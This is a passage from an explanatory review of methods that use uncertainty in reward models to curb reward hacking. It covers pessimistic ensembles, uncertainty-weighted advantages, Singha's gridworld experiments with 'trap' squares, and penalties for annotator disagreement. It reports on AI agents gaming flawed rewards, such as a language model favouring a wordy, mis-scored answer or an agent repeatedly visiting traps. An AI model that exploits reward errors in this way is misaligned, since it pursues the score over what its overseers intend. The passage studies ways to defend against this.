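The language model would favour the first response at a β of 10 and the second at a β of 1. At a β of 0.5, the normal formula gives a value below the lowest score in the ensemble, which Hahami and colleagues regard as too pessimistic. They still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, because five members are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance has a typical error of about 71%. The lowest-score rule also depends on centring. If one member's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', that member will usually determine the minimum, and the ensemble will be little better than a single model.

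The size of the penalty doesn't follow from the uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary as for the limit on how far the language model moves, but they note that the two could differ. They also start from a different point and derive an optimistic version that adds σ²/(2β) instead of subtracting it. If a developer's distribution for the rewards were exactly right, they could use the mean and not be disappointed on average. The penalty protects against a wrong distribution, which is a realistic concern when the ensemble is small and the responses are unfamiliar.

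The paper contains no experiments. It reports that Coste and colleagues (2024) reduced reward hacking with pessimistic ensemble rules, and that Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions but found that ensemble members can share failures. A penalty based on disagreement between members cannot catch an error they all make.

Another approach is to give uncertain scores less influence without making them lower. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this to a common training method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In their illustration, a wordy, repetitive answer gets a mistaken score of 20 while a good, concise one gets 8. The group average is 9, so training encourages the bad answer and slightly discourages the good one. Their method multiplies each response's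 difference from the average by

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where the signal variance measures real differences within the group and the noise variance comes from the width of the response's prediction interval. With a signal variance of 4, the multiplier is 0.8 for a noise variance of 1 and 0.1 for a noise variance of 36. An uncertain response then has little effect on training in either direction.

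The intervals are designed to contain a new human rating 90% of the time, so they include variation between annotators as well as epistemic uncertainty. Pan and colleagues found that, on the half of each test set with the narrowest intervals, their model explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in ratings for three datasets, slightly more than the best alternatives. They left a full evaluation of language-model training to future work, so the results don't yet show that the method reduces reward hacking.

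### Lowering scores that divide people

A penalty on epistemic uncertainty disappears as evidence accumulates, but a penalty on disagreement can remain however many comparisons are collected. Suppose everyone values one answer at 1, while 60% of people value another at 3 and the rest value it at −0.5. The second answer has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 2.94. With β = 1, the normal formula lowers its score to 0.13, so the language model would favour the first answer, even though the second is better on average and most people prefer it. If the same variance had come from a lack of data, further comparisons might have reduced it to 0.1 and raised the score to 1.55.

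Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, penalises both kinds of uncertainty in the same way. An action's score is

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(a\,\sigma_m+b\,\sigma_h)},$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement between several estimates of the action's value, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between annotators, and λ, *a* and *b* set the strength of the discount. If λ, *a* and *b* are all 1, an action with a mean of 10 scores 5 when either kind of disagreement is 1 and the other is 0. More data could restore the score to 10 in one case but not in the other.

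Singha tested the method in grids where an agent had to reach a goal worth 10 points while avoiding "traps", squares that gave 4 points but did not serve the real objective. Three simulated annotators supplied the rewards. In the largest grid, an ordinary learning agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while the agent with discounted scores visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Another table lists 141 and 10 visits for a grid of the same size. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha attributes this to avoiding the traps, but 1.2 is also far below the 10 points for reaching the goal, so the agent may have avoided the traps partly by achieving little overall.

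The method assumes that rewards are more misleading where uncertainty is greater. That may be reasonable for a trap that annotators disagree about, but it is doubtful for a poem that some people like and others don't. The formula also needs a meaningful zero, which reward models trained on comparisons don't have. If two responses score −4 and −3 and the discount halves only the first score, the worse and less certain response wins, −2 to −3. Adding 10 to both original scores changes none of the predicted preferences, but after the discount the better response wins, 7 to 3.

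There can be good reasons to penalise disagreement. Risk-averse scoring helped in the jailbreak experiment because the annotation criteria conflicted over answers that were helpful to the user but harmful. A developer may also decide that serious harm to a few people outweighs a small benefit to many. But variance doesn't contain the information needed to decide whose losses matter. An answer that a tenth of people love can have the same variance as one that a tenth find harmful. A low percentile of the scores at least distinguishes the two. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, disagreements about length and format were far more common than disagreements about whether to refuse, so a general penalty on variance would mostly affect matters of taste.

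Developers can also use estimates of disagreement to ask users what they want or to offer different answers to different people. Zhang and colleagues used their estimates to find questionable items in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers. They ranked the prompts by how much people would probably disagree about the answers, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, and the judge always favoured the answer that complied. Another eight were ambiguous. In six of these, one of the models asked for clarification, and it lost five times. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability, because the judge penalises models for following a reasonable policy on questions that divide people.
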